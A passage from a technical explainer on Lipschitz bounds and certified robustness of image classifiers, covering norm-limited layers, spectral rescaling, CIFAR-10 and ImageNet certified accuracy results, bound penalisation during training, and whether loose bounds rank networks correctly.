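With a bound of exactly 103, the certified radius would be 0.07. If the bound were 42 times as large, which is the higher of Bose's two gaps for the tighter method, the radius would be 0.0017, less than half a brightness step in a single pixel. With a gap of 10⁴⁰, it would be 7 × 10⁻⁴². Neither of these smaller radii would be useful, although the network may be no more fragile than before.

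The same comparison includes a network with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. Its margin of 0.34 on this image gives a certified radius of about 0.24. Although this margin is 30 times smaller than the ResNet's, the certified radius is more than three times the distance at which the ResNet fails.

### Networks built to have norm at most 1

If every layer has norm at most 1, the product bound is at most 1 however deep the network is. The certified radius is then the margin divided by √2, with no further estimation needed.

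A limit of 1 doesn't make a network robust by itself. Dividing all the scores of an ordinary network by its product bound also gives a constant of at most 1, but it divides the margins by the same number, so the certificates don't change. Training has to produce large margins under the limit. To certify a radius ε, the margin must exceed √2 · ε, and one common loss function penalises any shortfall:

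loss = max(0, √2 · ε − M)

For ε = 36/255, a standard radius in this field, the required margin is 0.20.

The layers should also lose as little of the permitted sensitivity as possible. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) note in *LipNeXt* that the product bound can be tight when the weight matrices are orthogonal or nearly so. An orthogonal matrix stretches all directions equally, so consecutive layers can't be misaligned. According to *Lipschitz Thinking*, a ReLU network with norm-limited layers can't represent |x| at full slope, so many designs use activations that never flatten the signal, such as sorting pairs of values or taking absolute values.

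#### Spectral rescaling

An older way to limit a layer's norm, called AOL, divides each column of the weight matrix W by a number of its own. For column i, this is the square root of the sum of the absolute values in row i of WᵀW. The result always has norm at most 1, but sometimes much less. In 2024, Delattre and colleagues reduced this loss by applying Gram iteration to WᵀW first and taking a correspondingly higher root of the sums. For example:

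```
      1  1  0               2   1   1
W  =  1  0  1      WᵀW  =   1   2  −1
      0  1 −1               1  −1   2
```

W has norm √3 ≈ 1.73. The absolute values in each row of WᵀW add up to 4, so AOL divides every column by 2, which reduces the norm to 0.866. One Gram step raises the norm to 0.931, and a second raises it to 0.965. It never exceeds 1.

They used the rescaled weights in residual layers of the form

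x − 2WR² · ReLU(Wᵀx + b)

where R is the diagonal matrix of rescaling factors. The rule for adding branches would give such a layer a bound of 3. But if V = WR and D lists the slopes of the ReLUs, the layer's Jacobian is I − 2VDVᵀ. The eigenvalues of VDVᵀ are between 0 and 1, so those of the Jacobian are between −1 and 1, and the layer's constant is at most 1.

On CIFAR-10, a network with 30 convolutional and 10 dense layers of this type certified 64.64% of test images at a radius of 0.141 (36/255), compared with 63.72% for AOL. Its accuracy without perturbations was 73.38%, versus 72.41% for AOL. The gains on CIFAR-100 were similar.

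#### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Each of these percentages is a certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network both classifies correctly and certifies at the given radius. *LiST* (2026) explains that the true share of correct and robust predictions is at least the certified accuracy and at most the accuracy under any particular attack.

The best convolutional results in the comparison by Hu and colleagues come from BRONet, introduced in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*. Its layers preserve length because they apply a reflection at every frequency. LipNeXt replaces convolutions with orthogonal matrices that mix the channels and one-pixel shifts of some channels, so its results show what norm limits can achieve in general rather than with convolutions specifically.

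The table gives percentages for CIFAR-10. "Generated images" means that the training set also included synthetic images from a diffusion model.

| Network | Year | No perturbation | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral rescaling | 2024 | 73.4 | 64.6 | 55.4 | 46.8 |
| BRONet | 2025 | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| BRONet, generated images | 2025 | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
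| LipNeXt | 2026 | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| LipNeXt, larger, generated images | 2026 | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

Without generated images, the 2024 network still has the highest certified accuracy at the largest radius, in exchange for lower accuracy on unmodified images. Adding generated images raises certified accuracy more than changing from BRONet to LipNeXt does. For BRONet, the gain is 7.7 percentage points at the smallest radius and 12 points at the largest.

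On ImageNet, at a radius of 36/255, BRONet certifies 37.6% of test images, or 40.7% when trained with generated images. LipNeXt, with two billion parameters and no generated images, reaches 41.2%. At a radius of 1, a separately trained LipNeXt certifies 22.4%, compared with 14.2% for the earlier convolutional network LiResNet. However, this LipNeXt classifies only 41.0% of unmodified images correctly.

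These radii are visually small. A perturbation of norm 36/255 can change one colour value by 36 brightness steps. Spread evenly over all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, it changes each by about 0.65 of a step. In a 224 by 224 colour image, it changes each value by less than a tenth of a step.

### Making the bound tight by penalising it

Kuang and colleagues argue that the product bound is loose largely because ordinary training does not penalise high values of it. A large network can compute nearly the same function with many different weights, so training that penalises the bound can move towards weights for which it is tighter. The bound then acts as an inductive bias, a preference for some solutions over others that fit the data equally well.

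They prove this for a simplified case, a chain of square matrices without activations whose product is the identity, so the true Lipschitz constant is 1. The product bound reaches its minimum of 1 only if each matrix stretches all directions equally.

For real networks, their training method minimises

classification loss + μ · product bound

and regularly multiplies μ by the current bound divided by the desired limit. If the bound is 20 and the limit is 10, the penalty doubles.

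Their comparison with other Lipschitz-limited designs used fully connected networks on MNIST. The cosine and sine activation had the lowest training loss at seven of ten Lipschitz limits between 10 and 100. At a limit of 100, its loss was 2.5 times lower than that of Sandwich, a design based on LipSDP. CPL, another design, did better at the three strictest limits.

An ordinary ReLU network with the same penalty helps separate the effect of training from that of the activation. It also had a lower loss than Sandwich at the three loosest limits, but at a limit of 10 its loss was 7.5 times higher. The new activation therefore matters most when the limit is strict, since the penalty alone is enough at loose limits.

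The differences in loss hardly affected test accuracy, which was between 98.05% and 98.79% for every method and limit. The new activation had a clearer advantage in autoencoders, which compress an image to a few numbers and reconstruct it. With the Lipschitz constant limited to 1 in a learned measure of distance, autoencoders using the new activation had a training error 12 to 24% below that of principal component analysis, the best linear method. None of the other designs improved on principal component analysis by more than about half a percent. These experiments all used MNIST, so they don't establish that the approach works for deep convolutional networks.

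### Whether loose bounds still rank networks correctly

A bound that is far too high could still be useful for comparing networks if it were too high by a similar factor for each one. Khromov and Singh found some support for this when they trained convolutional networks of increasing width on CIFAR-100. The product bound, the largest Jacobian norm and the test loss all rose until the networks were just large enough to fit the training data, then fell as the networks became wider still.

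The agreement was rougher for fully connected networks followed through training. At a width of 256, the largest Jacobian norm grew 63-fold and the product bound 66-fold. At a width of 65,536, the norm grew 40-fold and the bound 10-fold. By both measures, sensitivity increased more in the narrower network, but the bound greatly understates the increase in the wider one.

Ranking networks by their product bounds is not guaranteed to match their actual sensitivity, because the bound depends on how the weights express a function as well as on the function. Kuang and colleagues prove that every ReLU network has an exact equivalent with an arbitrarily large product bound. Rescaling hidden units can raise the bound as well as lower it. For example, if two layers each leave their two inputs unchanged, multiplying one hidden unit's incoming weight by 1,000 and dividing its outgoing weight by 1,000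 raises the bound from 1 to 1,000. The network would then appear more sensitive than one that is actually 500 times as sensitive. Finding the rescaling that minimizes the bound before comparing networks removes this particular error.

The looseness of data-free bounds compounds from layer to layer, so a comparison between a shallow and a deep network may reflect little more than the number of layers. Comparisons are safest between networks with the same architecture and training procedure, or between channels of one layer.

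Of Bose's two fully connected networks, the one with twice the product bound had the lower measured ratio, 18.91 against 27.93. We can conclude little from so few numbers, because the reversal could be real or could result from the different ways of choosing pairs.

Even ranking networks by their true Lipschitz constants wouldn't necessarily rank them by robustness. Multiplying all of a network's scores by 10 makes the constant ten times larger, but it doesn't change any prediction or how far an input must move to change its prediction. The comparison also has to account for the margins.

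Local bounds avoid some of these difficulties. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) compared an ordinarily trained network with one trained for robustness. It computed local bounds over regions of various sizes around sampled inputs, and separately attacked both networks with perturbations of norm 1/256 to 1/2. The bounds and the attacks gave the same robustness ranking. But these bounds are much tighter than the product bound and require inputs, so this result doesn't show that a data-free bound would have ranked the two networks correctly.
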